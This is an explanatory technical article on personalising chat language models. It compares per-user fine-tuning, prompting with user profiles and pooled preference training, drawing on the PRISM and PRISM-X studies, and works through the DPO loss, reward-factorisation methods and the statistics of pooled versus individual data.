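# Personalising language models: individual fine-tuning, prompting and pooled preferences compared

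## The three strategies and the two questions that separate them

Personalising a conversational language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, means fitting its replies to the person asking. Companies have usually trained one model and served it to everyone, although people differ over how long, frank or warm a reply should be. Developers can respond to these differences in several ways. Personalised fine-tuning uses an individual's choices between replies to change the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its output. Personalised prompting leaves the weights alone and adds information about the individual to the text the model processes before it answers. In pooled fine-tuning, the developer trains on the preferences of many people and gives them all the same model.

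Products mostly rely on prompting. Academic work has often favoured fine-tuning and has tested it largely on simulated users, which are language models or scoring rules that stand in for people. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the strategies with 530 people, who had supplied some of the training preferences two years earlier.

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives three models' replies to the same remark, "Drinking alcohol is not a sin." The remark came from a participant in PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and chat models from 2023. The participant had earlier written that an AI system should behave like a human being, be accurate on work and school matters, and otherwise be a friend and a good listener. An off-the-shelf model with no information about the participant advised responsible drinking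 and listed the dangers of excess. A model with pooled fine-tuning, which also had the participant's statement in its prompt, said the participant seemed to have nothing against alcohol, then offered creative writing and word games. The model with personalised fine-tuning treated the remark as an opinion, said that views on drinking vary with culture and upbringing, and asked why the participant held this one.

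Li and colleagues thought the last reply fit best. However, they chose this single example themselves, and the participant never saw the two replies from the fine-tuned models. The example also doesn't include personalised prompting alone, which would have given the off-the-shelf model the participant's statement and changed nothing else. The second reply combines that step with pooled fine-tuning, so it is unclear which of the two produced the word games.

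Information about a user usually goes in the system prompt, a block of instructions that a developer sets before the conversation and that applies to every turn. In PRISM-X, the plain prompt told the model to hold a conversation and keep to about 50 words. Kirk and colleagues personalised it by adding the user's age, gender, employment and similar facts. A fuller version also included the user's own statement about AI behaviour and a profile that another language model had written from the user's past conversations.

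### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

Fine-tuning of this kind starts from preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two replies, one of which a person chose over the other. To learn from such choices a developer needs an assumption about how they arise, and most adopt the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each reply a score and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between the scores:

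P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding five points to both scores changes nothing. The formula also allows for inconsistency, since the lower-scoring reply still wins some of the time.

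A model that scores replies in this way is called a reward model. Developers train it on preference pairs until the replies people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure for using a reward model before proposing a simpler one. In the standard procedure, the chat model produces replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the chat model towards high scores. A penalty keeps the chat model close to its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on.

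Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began with the quantity that the older procedure maximises, which is the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The best solution to that problem has a known form. Rearranged, it expresses the reward of any reply y through the model's own probabilities:

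r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

In this expression π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the reply, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Z(x) is a normalising term that is very costly to compute. It depends on the prompt alone, however, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity that training drives down, for every pair in which a person chose A over B:

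loss = −log σ( β log [ π(A|x) / π₀(A|x) ] − β log [ π(B|x) / π₀(B|x) ] )

The loss falls as training raises the probability of the chosen reply by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen reply, A, and halved that of the rejected reply, B, with β at 0.5, the value in PRISM-X. The score gap is then 0.69, which corresponds to a two-in-three chance that a person picks A, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.41. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. With a larger β, the same shift in probabilities produces a larger score gap, so the model can fit the same choices while staying closer to its starting point.

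This loss does not record who made each choice. It rests on the assumption that, for a given prompt and pair of replies, every user has the same probability of preferring A, which Li and colleagues call "preference uniformity". They showed that when several people have compared the same two replies, the fitted probability is the share of votes, so the majority's favourite gets the higher score. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes an evenly split case in which one user wants a formal reply and another a casual one. The two signals cancel, both replies end up with about the same score, and neither user gets what they want.

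Pooled training accounts for more of the differences between people than this argument implies. Kirk and colleagues point out in PRISM-X that people with different tastes tend to ask about different things, so a model can infer from a prompt some of what its writer is likely to want. For instance, a model trained on pooled pairs may become gentler on requests about grief and terser on requests about spreadsheets, and so partly suit the people who send them without having any record of who they are.

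### Two contrasts in one table

PRISM-X crosses two choices that a developer faces: whether to carry out extra preference training, and whether to use information about the individual.

| | No information about the individual | Information about the individual |
|---|---|---|
| **No extra preference training** | Base model | Personalised prompting |
| **Extra training on many people's preference pairs** | Pooled fine-tuning | Personalised fine-tuning |

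The base model is the general-purpose chat model before any of this work. In PRISM-X it was Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights that its developer, Meta, had already tuned on generic preferences. The upper row therefore means no training beyond Meta's.

Discussions of personalisation tend to mix two questions that the table separates. The first is whether changing the weights works better than adding context, and answering it means comparing the lower row with the upper right-hand cell. The second is whether information about the individual adds much once a developer has learned from the population, and the comparison here is between cells in the lower row.

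If personalised fine-tuning beats personalised prompting, that answers only the first question. Moving down the right-hand column brings in the individual's choices by a new route, but also the choices of everyone else in the dataset. If pooled fine-tuning beats prompting by nearly as much, then most of the advantage comes from the pooled data, and a company could get it without storing anything about a particular user. Conversely, a small gap between personalised and pooled fine-tuning is little evidence about prompting, which might still do well on a model that has had the extra training.

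Personalised fine-tuning has a confusing name, because it nearly always uses everyone's data. PRISM-X uses P-DPO, a method devised by Li and colleagues, which trains one shared model on all participants' preference pairs together with a user embedding, a learned set of numbers representing one user. A developer could instead train a separate model on each person's data alone. That would give a cleaner contrast with the population, but one person rarely supplies enough data. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, note that an individual's interactions are often too few for meaningful learning. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, put the usual number at 5 to 15 pairs. With so few pairs, a method also has to learn from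 other users' data.

Existing surveys tend to sort methods along one of these dimensions. Xie and colleagues divide them by whether the model is adapted during training or at inference, when it is producing a reply. Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization of Large Language Models*, divide them by the size of the target: a single user, a persona that a group of users shares, or the general public. They note that a finer target needs more data about each person. Every method has a position on both dimensions, and its position on one does not determine its position on the other.

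Labels in the literature can mislead for the same reason. Li and colleagues compared P-DPO on PRISM with what they called "vanilla DPO", but that model had each user's demographic details and statement in its prompt, so it belongs in the lower right-hand cell. The model that Kirk and colleagues trained with ordinary DPO for PRISM-X had no such text and belongs in the lower left. Comparison with Li's baseline therefore shows what a user embedding adds to a written description, while comparison with Kirk's shows what it adds when the model has no individual information.

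### The PRISM dataset

Filling all four cells requires preference pairs from many people, a record of who made each choice, and some description of each person. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides all three. The researchers collected the data between 22 November and 22 December 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and 68,371 rated replies, or about 46 ratings per person.

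Participants first completed a survey. Besides demographic questions, it asked them to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave and to describe in their own words the "characteristics, personality traits or features" it should show and anything they did not want to see. A separate question asked about their values and guiding principles in life, and participants also rated how important various qualities in a model were to them. Most agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. Scores for whether a model should reflect their own values varied widely around an average of 54.

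Each participant then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them personally, and two on something people around them would disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a hidden number from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model continued the conversation and offered two replies at each later turn. Researchers can convert these ratings into preference pairs. Ryan and colleagues, for example, paired each reply with every other reply in the same turn, so four replies made six pairs, and dropped pairs whose ratings were less than 10% apart.

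Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so that length would not affect the ratings and participants would not tire. This makes PRISM a poor guide to how people judge long answers. All participants wrote in English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people, even though it includes groups of 300 in Britain and in the United States that the researchers matched to census figures. The researchers deliberately emphasised values and controversy because they expected people to disagree on those topics. Individual tastes may matter less when people ask for working code.

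In the dataset's American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared beside three randomly chosen others. This result is often used to argue for personalisation, and Kirk and colleagues concluded that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. The figure alone doesn't show that people have different tastes, because models also vary in quality from one prompt to the next, which would split first choices even among people with identical tastes. Their stronger evidence is that when different people wrote near-identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", their ratings still diverged.

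Most other preference datasets cannot support this kind of study. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, an early and widely used collection, does not identify who made each choice. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two unnamed models, gathers far more votes than PRISM but generally without a lasting identifier for each voter. *PEARL* (2026), a study of how systems can adapt when tastes change, compares five datasets on identifiers, user descriptions, numerical ratings and the number of replies per prompt, and finds that only PRISM has everything the study needs. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, comes closest among the others and has user identifiers, but the median contributor supplied fewer than five items.

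Some other datasets are partial exceptions. An early Chatbot Arena release includes user IDs for its 33,000 conversations, which came from 13,383 users. Ryan and colleagues kept users with at least five preference pairs, then removed requests that offered little scope for personalisation and pairs on which automated judges agreed. Only 131 users remained, compared with 723 from PRISM after the same filtering. Reddit TL;DR, which *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses alongside PRISM, includes annotator IDs, but its annotators compared summaries of posts and held no conversations. The most substantial new dataset is Community Alignment, which has 15,000 participants in five countries according to *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026). *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that at least ten people judged each of 2,582 of its prompts,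 so researchers can directly observe disagreement over the same request.

### Reading win rates and odds ratios

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which one system's reply is preferred to another's, so 50% means no difference. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) studied a system that picks the best of ten models' replies to each request. When the system used both the request and the user's tastes, its win rate against always serving Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 65%. With the request alone it was 54%, so most of the gain came from information about the user. For a single pair of replies, 65% corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of about 0.62. Both win rates are predictions from a statistical model of Chatbot Arena votes, and nobody voted on the system's own selections.

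A win rate depends on the opponent, so a rate against a weak base model is not comparable with one against a strong rival. It also depends on how ties are counted. Fradkin and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side, whereas Li and colleagues count it as a win for both, so under their rule two evenly matched systems can both score above 50%.

Odds ratios appear where people choose among more than two replies. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between two options. In PRISM-X, where participants picked one of four opening replies, the odds ratio for personalised fine-tuning against the base model was 1.46. The statistical model behind that figure implies odds of 1.46 to 1 in a direct choice between the two. That is a win rate of about 59%, which is nine percentage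 points above an even split, not 46. The 95% confidence interval was 1.30 to 1.65, or a win rate of roughly 57% to 62%.

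## How information about a user gets into the weights or the prompt

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in PRISM-X, uses 4,096 numbers per token. The model's weights then turn the sequence of vectors into a reply. A developer can personalise the reply by changing the weights, adding words to the input, or inserting vectors that match no word in the vocabulary. P-DPO, the personalised fine-tuning method in PRISM-X, changes the weights and inserts such vectors.

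### Soft tokens and a shared bank in P-DPO

Engineers call an inserted vector of this kind a soft token. Training adjusts its numbers as it does the model's weights, so a soft token can encode a preference the user has never stated. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues placed a user embedding made up of ten soft tokens before each prompt.

Ten tokens of 4,096 numbers come to 40,960 numbers per person, far more than a few dozen choices can pin down. Li and colleagues therefore proposed building every embedding from a shared bank of K components, each of them a full set of soft tokens. A user has one weight for each component, and the embedding is the weighted sum:

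e = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_K V_K

Here V₁ to V_K are the components shared by all users, and w₁ to w_K are one user's weights. Training fits both to everyone's preference pairs. With K = 10, one of the values that Li and colleagues tried on PRISM, the components and the weights for 1,500 users take about 425,000 numbers. A separate embedding for each user would take 61 million in total.

A small example shows how the sharing works. Let K be 3, and shrink each component to a single soft token of four numbers.

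| | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ | Resulting soft token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Component** | (2, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 2, 1) | |
| **Ana's weights** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | (2, 1, 0, 1.5) |
| **Ben's weights** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | (0, 1, 2, 1.5) |

Suppose Ana and Ben both write that they have failed a driving test, and both see the same two replies. Ana picks A, which is sympathetic, and Ben picks B, which lists things to practise. Standard DPO has to assign both users the same probability of choosing A, so the lowest average loss it can reach on these two choices is 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of one half. P-DPO puts each user's soft token before the prompt, so the model can learn to favour A after Ana's token and B after Ben's. The same updates also change the bank. Both users put weight on V₂, so when Ana's choices change V₂, they also change Ben's embedding. A user who has made few choices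 therefore benefits from the choices of people with similar weights.

The loss has two parts:

loss = α × (DPO loss with the user's own embedding) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with a generic embedding)

The number α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose training has brought the first loss for Ana's choice down to 0.41, as in the earlier example of DPO. Her choice and Ben's cancel out under the generic embedding, so the second loss is still 0.69. With α at 0.5, the value Li and colleagues used in their simulated tests, the combined loss is 0.55.

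The generic embedding is for new users. It is trained on every pair in the dataset without identifying who made the choice, so a model that uses it should behave much like one with pooled fine-tuning. If α were 1, the generic embedding would receive no training, and the model would have no sensible starting point for a new user. Li and colleagues also let a developer add a written description of the user after the soft tokens, which gives a new user some personalisation immediately. Giving new users their own embeddings requires further training on their choices.

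When P-DPO generates a reply, only the soft tokens differ between users. Training also changes the model's weights, but it uses everyone's preference pairs, and all users share the resulting weights. Calling P-DPO a weight-based method therefore obscures the fact that its user-specific part enters the model as input, where a written profile would go. The bank of K components also limits this user-specific part. If K is small, the bank may have no component for a preference that few other users in the data share.

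### Reward models that infer a user from a few choices

P-DPO looks up each user by an ID number, so it can personalise only for people whose choices were in its training data. Variational preference learning (VPL) replaces the lookup with a trained encoder, a network that takes a handful of a person's choices and outputs a vector z describing that person (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024, *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*).

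An existing language model turns each prompt and reply into a vector. A small network combines the vectors for the chosen and rejected replies in each pair, and a further layer merges the pairs into a mean and a spread for every number in z. The reward model takes a new reply and a value of z drawn from this distribution, and outputs a score, r(x, y, z). The Bradley–Terry formula converts differences in score into probabilities as before, except that the scores now depend on the user. Training improves the prediction of each person's choices, with a penalty when the distribution of z strays far from a standard bell curve, which discourages the encoder from memorising individuals.

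A new user would answer two to eight questions from a fixed survey, and the encoder would then estimate z in a single pass, without further training. The spread of this estimate indicates how uncertain the system still is about that user. Poddar and colleagues used it to select the questions whose answers would provide the most information about z. A question that everyone answers the same way provides none, however strongly people feel about it. In simulated robot tasks, this selection halved the number of questions needed for the same performance.

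VPL produces a reward model, which a developer still has to connect to a chat model. One difficulty is that scores for different users can end up on very different scales, because a user's choices determine only which of two replies scores higher and roughly by how much. A chat model trained on all these scores at once may learn poorly. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced the raw score with the probability that the user would prefer the reply to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1.

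A more serious problem is that nothing forces the reward model to use z. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can collapse into a single reward model for everyone. Choices are noisy and hard to compress into one vector, so z may carry little useful information early in training. The reward model also receives the whole prompt and reply, and can predict many choices from those alone. Once its predictions no longer depend on z, the encoder gets no signal about how to improve, and the penalty pulls every user's distribution towards the same bell curve.

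Kim and Kim exposed the failure by reversing every choice in a user's history to create an imaginary user with opposite tastes. A working encoder gave the two users mean vectors with roughly opposite signs, while a collapsed one gave them the same vector. On a toy dataset about pets, VPL worked with a Llama model of 3 billion weights but collapsed with one of 8 billion. Kim and Kim's remedy adds a loss term that is smallest when the two vectors point in opposite directions. It also lets the vector have less influence when a user's choices are ambiguous.

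Collapse makes it harder to tell whether knowing the individual adds much to knowing the population. If a personalised model barely beats a pooled one, individual tastes may matter little, or the model may have stopped using the vector that describes those tastes. Comparing win rates cannot distinguish these explanations, but reversing the choices, as Kim and Kim did, can help.

#### Writing a reward as a weighted sum

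*Personalization via reward factorization*, or PReF, uses a more rigid structure. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that a few shared scoring functions underlie everyone's preferences and that people differ only in how much weight they give to each:

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + λᵢ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λᵢ_J φ_J(x, y)

The functions φ₁ to φ_J score a reply, and the λs are the weights of user i. Suppose there are two functions, which happen to track brevity and warmth. Reply A scores 0.2 for brevity and 0.9 for warmth, and reply B scores 0.8 and 0.3. If Ana's weights are 1 and 3, her weighted totals are 2.9 for A and 1.7 for B, and she prefers A with a probability of 77%. If Ben's weights are 3 and 1, his totals are 1.5 and 2.7, and he prefers A with a probability of 23%.

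The developer does not choose these functions in advance, because a neural network learns them together with each user's weights. To find a starting point for training, Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of replies. They then apply singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a large table by a few underlying patterns. Starting from random numbers gave unstable results because the functions and weights multiply each other. Doubling every weight and halving every function would leave all predictions unchanged, so the procedure penalises large weights to fix the scale.

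When a new user arrives, the functions stay fixed and only the weights are unknown. Estimating them is ordinary logistic regression, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. After each answer, PReF selects the pair of replies for which uncertainty about the weights most affects the prediction. If Ana has so far compared only short replies with long ones, a good next question compares a warm reply with a cool one of the same length. Shenfeld and colleagues ask 10 to 20 questions selected this way, and found that random questions took more than 40 answers to match the results of 15 selected ones.

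PReF leaves the chat model's weights unchanged. It uses the personal reward function to steer the model as it writes, or to pick the best of several finished replies. Its main weakness is that learning the shared functions requires many people to have judged the same pairs. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts and rarely overlapped, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models simulate users until each prompt had 50 judgements. The functions they learned from PRISM are therefore based partly on a model's predictions of what people would choose.

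### A separate model for each person

The most literal form of personalisation trains a model on only one person's data. Shenfeld and colleagues included this as a baseline and found that it needed about 25 times as much data per user to match PReF. An ordinary reward model has millions or billions of weights, and a few dozen choices from one user leave most of them undetermined.

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) makes a separate model for each user more practical by reducing the number of weights that must be learned from that user's choices. All users answer the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, choosing among several replies to each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, uses the questions and replies, but not the users' choices, to propose 20 features on which the replies differ, such as humour. A smaller language model scores every reply on every feature from 1 to 5.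 Each user's choices then determine only 20 weights, one for each feature.

FaST uses this personal reward model to rank several replies from a chat model to each question, then fine-tunes the chat model on the ranking. It repeats the cycle with the improved model. Learning the feature weights for eight simulated users took about seven seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 50 minutes on a high-end graphics chip to train eight conventional reward models. Fine-tuning the chat model takes additional time.

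Thonet and colleagues point out that a separate model could run on the user's device, so the user's choices would never have to leave it. They also argue that a company could show people their feature weights and let them opt out of some. FaST uses no other user's choices, but it still draws on other people, because its features come from a model that has learned from enormous numbers of them how replies tend to differ.

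### Describing the user in words

Prompting methods leave the chat model unchanged and differ in where they get the text about the user. A demographic description is the easiest to produce, but the model has to infer the person's tastes from it. Two people with the same description get the same prompt, even if their tastes differ.

For PRISM-X, GPT-4o wrote a brief profile of each participant from their demographics, statement about AI behaviour, past conversations and preferences at each turn. GPT-4o could not check whether the profile would lead to better replies, so an accurate profile could still be of little use to the model that received it.

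Developers can also put a user's choices directly in the prompt, without summarising them. Thonet and colleagues tested one version that includes all of a user's answers and another that retrieves only the answers to questions similar to the current one. Retrieval keeps the prompt short and the evidence relevant. If a user asks about bread, for example, the prompt can include her earlier preference for the more technical of two explanations of yeast. Retrieval helps less with a new subject, where no past choice resembles the request.

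Memory features in products such as ChatGPT collect information about the user over successive conversations. Ryan and colleagues imitated this by having a language model write one to five observations about the user after each interaction, adding them to a running list, and putting the whole list into the prompt. After 50 interactions, the list would contain 50 to 250 entries. This simple version has no step for removing outdated observations or reconciling "prefers short answers" with a later note that the user asked for more detail.

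#### Testing the description in SynthesizeMe

A choice between two replies shows what a person preferred but not why. The chosen reply may have been shorter, kinder or more accurate, and a profile writer has to guess which of these mattered. SynthesizeMe, a method by Ryan and colleagues, tests such guesses against choices it has set aside.

The procedure splits a user's preference pairs into a training set and a validation set. A language model that knows nothing about the user reads a training pair, proposes a reason the person might prefer one of the replies, and predicts the choice. The procedure discards the reasoning when the prediction is wrong. It does this ten times with different random subsets, uses each resulting batch of reasons to predict the validation choices, and keeps the batch that predicts them best. A model then writes a persona, a short description of the user, from these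 reasons and the corresponding choices. The procedure runs another ten trials with the persona in the prompt to select the past choices that are most useful as examples. The finished prompt contains the persona and those examples.

Ryan and colleagues refined SynthesizeMe's instructions for writing the persona with an automatic prompt optimiser, using data from PRISM users. They then reused those instructions for Chatbot Arena users. They built SynthesizeMe to help a language model predict which reply a user would choose, but the text it produces could also go in a chat model's prompt.

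Testing on set-aside choices is clearly better than using an unchecked profile, but the tests are small. A user with 10 pairs might have four in the validation set. A batch of reasons that predicts no better than a coin toss would get all four right one time in 16. With ten such batches, the chance that at least one does so is 48% if their errors are independent. The selected persona could therefore have been chosen by luck, and only more choices from the same person would reduce that risk.

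### Hybrids of training and prompting

In the prompting methods so far, the chat model has not been specially trained to use what it is told about a person. *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) adds that training, treating each user as a small learning problem. Each training step picks a user, places four or eight of that user's past choices in the prompt, and adds a new request for which the user's preference is known. The loss compares the preferred and rejected replies to the new request, much as in DPO, and the update changes weights that all users share. Over many users, the model learns to use a few examples of someone's choices to write a reply that suits them.

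A new user then only needs to choose between a few pairs of replies. These choices go into the prompt, and the weights stay the same. Singh and colleagues note that N choices between two replies provide at most N bits of information, so eight choices can distinguish at most 256 kinds of user. Optionally, the model can write a description of the user before it answers. Training favours descriptions closer to the true one.

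FSPO needs choices from many users and a record of who made each one. Singh and colleagues used language models to generate more than a million synthetic preferences, and one of their tasks had 1,500 invented people. A model made each person's choices from a written description. When the description was too vague to determine a choice, a model chose at random and added a detail to the description so that later choices would agree. Otherwise, someone whose description didn't mention diet might favour vegan recipes in one pair and steakhouses in the next. Real people may well like both, so these synthetic users are probably more consistent than the people who will use the system.

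*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to summarise a user's past choices or other information. This summariser writes eight candidate summaries, and each is given to a chat model whose weights are frozen. The procedure then calculates the DPO loss on a pair of replies for which the user's preference is known. The loss is lower when a summary makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, and reinforcement learning makes the summariser more likely to produce summaries with a low loss. A penalty keeps the summariser close to its original style, which helps keep the text readable.

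A summary lowers the loss only through information that the request does not already supply. If a question about quantum field theory shows that the user is an expert, saying so in the summary does not lower the loss. Chen and colleagues suggest this is why the summaries became shorter even though the loss did not penalise length. In a task about explaining science to people with different levels of education, their average length fell from 536 tokens to 53. For one user whose hidden profile was that of a child, the trained writer's summary specified "child-centric language and simple definitions". An optional second stage fine-tunes the chat model to use the summaries better.

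These hybrids blur the distinction between weights and context. FSPO keeps all its information about the individual in the prompt but depends on trained weights to use it. Without its second stage, POPI personalises the chat model only through its prompt, but the writer's weights were trained on many other users' choices. FSPO also allows a cleaner test of whether training helps than comparing P-DPO with prompting does, because a developer can give the same past choices to the model before and after FSPO training.

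### What each method costs

The token counts below come from different datasets and show only rough differences in scale.

| Method | Needed from each user | Stored for each user | Added to each prompt | What a new user requires | Can the user read and edit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P-DPO** | Choices in the training data | K weights | 10 soft tokens | Further training; generic embedding until then | No |
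| **FaST** | Under 100 answers | 20 feature weights and a tuned model | Nothing | A questionnaire and a training run | The feature weights only |
| **VPL** | 2–8 answers | One vector | Nothing; the vector goes to the reward model | One pass through the encoder | No |
| **PReF** | 10–20 answers | One weight per shared function | Nothing; more work while generating | A quick statistical fit | Only if someone labels the functions |
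| **Demographic prompt** | A few facts | Short text | 175 tokens | Nothing more | Yes |
| **Model-written profile** | Past conversations and choices | Text | 581 tokens | One summary | Yes |
| **Running memory** | Conversations | A list | A growing number of tokens | A first conversation | Yes |
| **SynthesizeMe** | Usually 5–15 pairs | Persona and example choices | Both texts | Many model calls, made once | Yes |
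| **FSPO** | 4 or 8 pairs | The pairs | About 3,200 tokens for 4 pairs | Nothing more | Yes, as a list of choices |
| **POPI** | 4 or 8 pairs | A summary | 53–321 tokens | One summary | Yes |

Storing a separate full model for each user would take too much space for any large service. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a million users would need 16 petabytes. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a shared model, need far less. P-DPO needs even less, because ten weights for each of a million users would fit in 40 megabytes at four bytes per weight.

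The main runtime overhead of prompting is the tokens it adds. Kirk and colleagues emphasise that P-DPO needed 10 tokens per user while their prompts needed 175 or 581. Part of that difference comes from the way they wrote the prompts. POPI's summaries use only 53 tokens, though it first has to train a model to write them. A profile stays the same from one turn to the next, so a provider can process it once and reuse the result. If PReF picks the best of 16 replies, the system has to generate 16 replies for every one the user sees, which the prompt length doesn't reflect.

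Text has an advantage over soft tokens when a company replaces its chat model. A soft token works only with the model it was trained with, so a new model requires new embeddings. Chen and colleagues gave POPI's summaries to eight other models, including commercial ones whose weights they could not access, without retraining the model that writes them.

Text also allows people to correct what a system holds about them. In PRISM-X, participants reread the statement about AI behaviour that each had written two years earlier. Although 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, 47% edited it, mostly with small changes. Users can't correct a list of ten weights in this way, because neither they nor the developer can tell what raising the fourth one would do. Deleting the list doesn't fully remove a person's influence, because their choices have also shaped the shared bank and the model's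 weights, as they would have in pooled fine-tuning.

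## Theory: when individual data should beat pooled data

How much people's tastes differ limits what any of these methods can gain, and how much of that gain a developer can get depends on how well a few choices reveal one person's taste. Simple arithmetic shows roughly what to expect from an experiment.

### What averaging costs

Suppose 60% of users want direct answers and 40% want answers with caveats, and both groups ask the same kinds of question. A pooled model that always answers directly satisfies 60% of users. A model that always had the user's preference as input would satisfy everyone, so information about individuals can raise the share of satisfied users by at most 40 percentage points.

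In practice a system will misjudge some people. If it identifies taste correctly 70% of the time in both groups, it satisfies 42 of every 60 users who want A and 28 of every 40 who want B, for a total of 70 in 100. That is ten more than the pooled model satisfies, but 18 users who used to get the right style now get the wrong one. Personalisation satisfies more users overall only when its accuracy exceeds the majority's share, here 60%. With a 90–10 split, the system would have to be right more than 90% of the time and could gain ten points at most.

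Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, consider a 51–49 split. A model that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while one that mixes the two answers in proportion leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. They express the cost of averaging as an inequality, where p is the probability that a given user prefers A:

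average of max(p, 1 − p) ≥ max(average of p, 1 − average of p)

The left side is the success rate of a system that has full information about each user's preferences, and the right side is the best success rate possible without that information. The two sides are equal when all users prefer the same option, even if some prefer it much more strongly than others. The gap also narrows when users choose inconsistently. If everyone in the 60–40 example picked their favoured style only 80% of the time, a system with full information would succeed 80% of the time and the pooled model 56%, so individual information could add at most 24 percentage points.

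So far the pooled model has used only the overall popularity of each style, but it can also use the prompt. Suppose the people who want A send mostly technical requests and the people who want B send mostly personal ones. If 80% of each group's requests are of its typical kind, then out of 100 requests, 56 are technical, 48 of them from people who want A, and 44 are personal, 32 of them from people who want B. A pooled model can learn to answer technical requests in style A and personal ones in style B, which gives the preferred style for 80 of the 100 requests.

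| Share of each group's requests that are typical of it | Requests the pooled model satisfies | Most that individual information can add |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40 points |
| 60% | 60% | 40 points |
| 70% | 70% | 30 points |
| 80% | 80% | 20 points |
| 90% | 90% | 10 points |

The prompt is a clue to taste here, and it has to pass the same 60% threshold as any other clue. Once it does, a user profile can help only with untypical requests, such as a personal question from someone who likes direct answers. The profile also has to pass a higher threshold. In the 80% case, 73% of personal requests come from people who want B, so a system should depart from B only if the profile identifies tastes correctly more than 73% of the time. For technical requests, the threshold is 86%.

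Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may explain why personalised fine-tuning had only a small advantage over pooled fine-tuning in PRISM-X. They found no "diversity alignment tax", a decline in how well a model serves each person when it is trained on people who want contradictory things. If participants came back with the same topics and writing style as two years earlier, the pooled model may already have been partly fitted to them.

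### What little data costs

The second limit is the amount of evidence about each person. Take a single trait, such as how much warmth adds to a reply's score, and let each user have their own value for it. Let t be the variance of these values across users, and s the noise variance of one comparison, meaning how uncertain a single choice leaves the estimate. A developer can estimate a user's value in three ways:

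- The population average has an expected squared error of t, if there are enough users to pin the average down.
- An estimate from the user's own n comparisons has an error of s/n.
- A blend that gives weight w to the user's own estimate and 1 − w to the average has an error of w²s/n + (1 − w)²t. This is smallest when w = nt/(nt + s), and the error is then ts/(nt + s).

For example, t = 0.2 and s = 4 are plausible values, though nobody measured them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, s is about 4 when two replies differ by one unit of warmth and are otherwise about equally good. With t at 0.2, a user whose taste for warmth is one standard deviation above average picks the warmer reply 61% of the time when the average user would pick each reply half the time.

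| Comparisons from the user | Error of the population average | Error of the user's own estimate | Error of the best blend | Weight on the user's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.160 | 20% |
| 7 | 0.200 | 0.571 | 0.148 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 50% |
| 22 | 0.200 | 0.182 | 0.095 | 52% |
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 83% |

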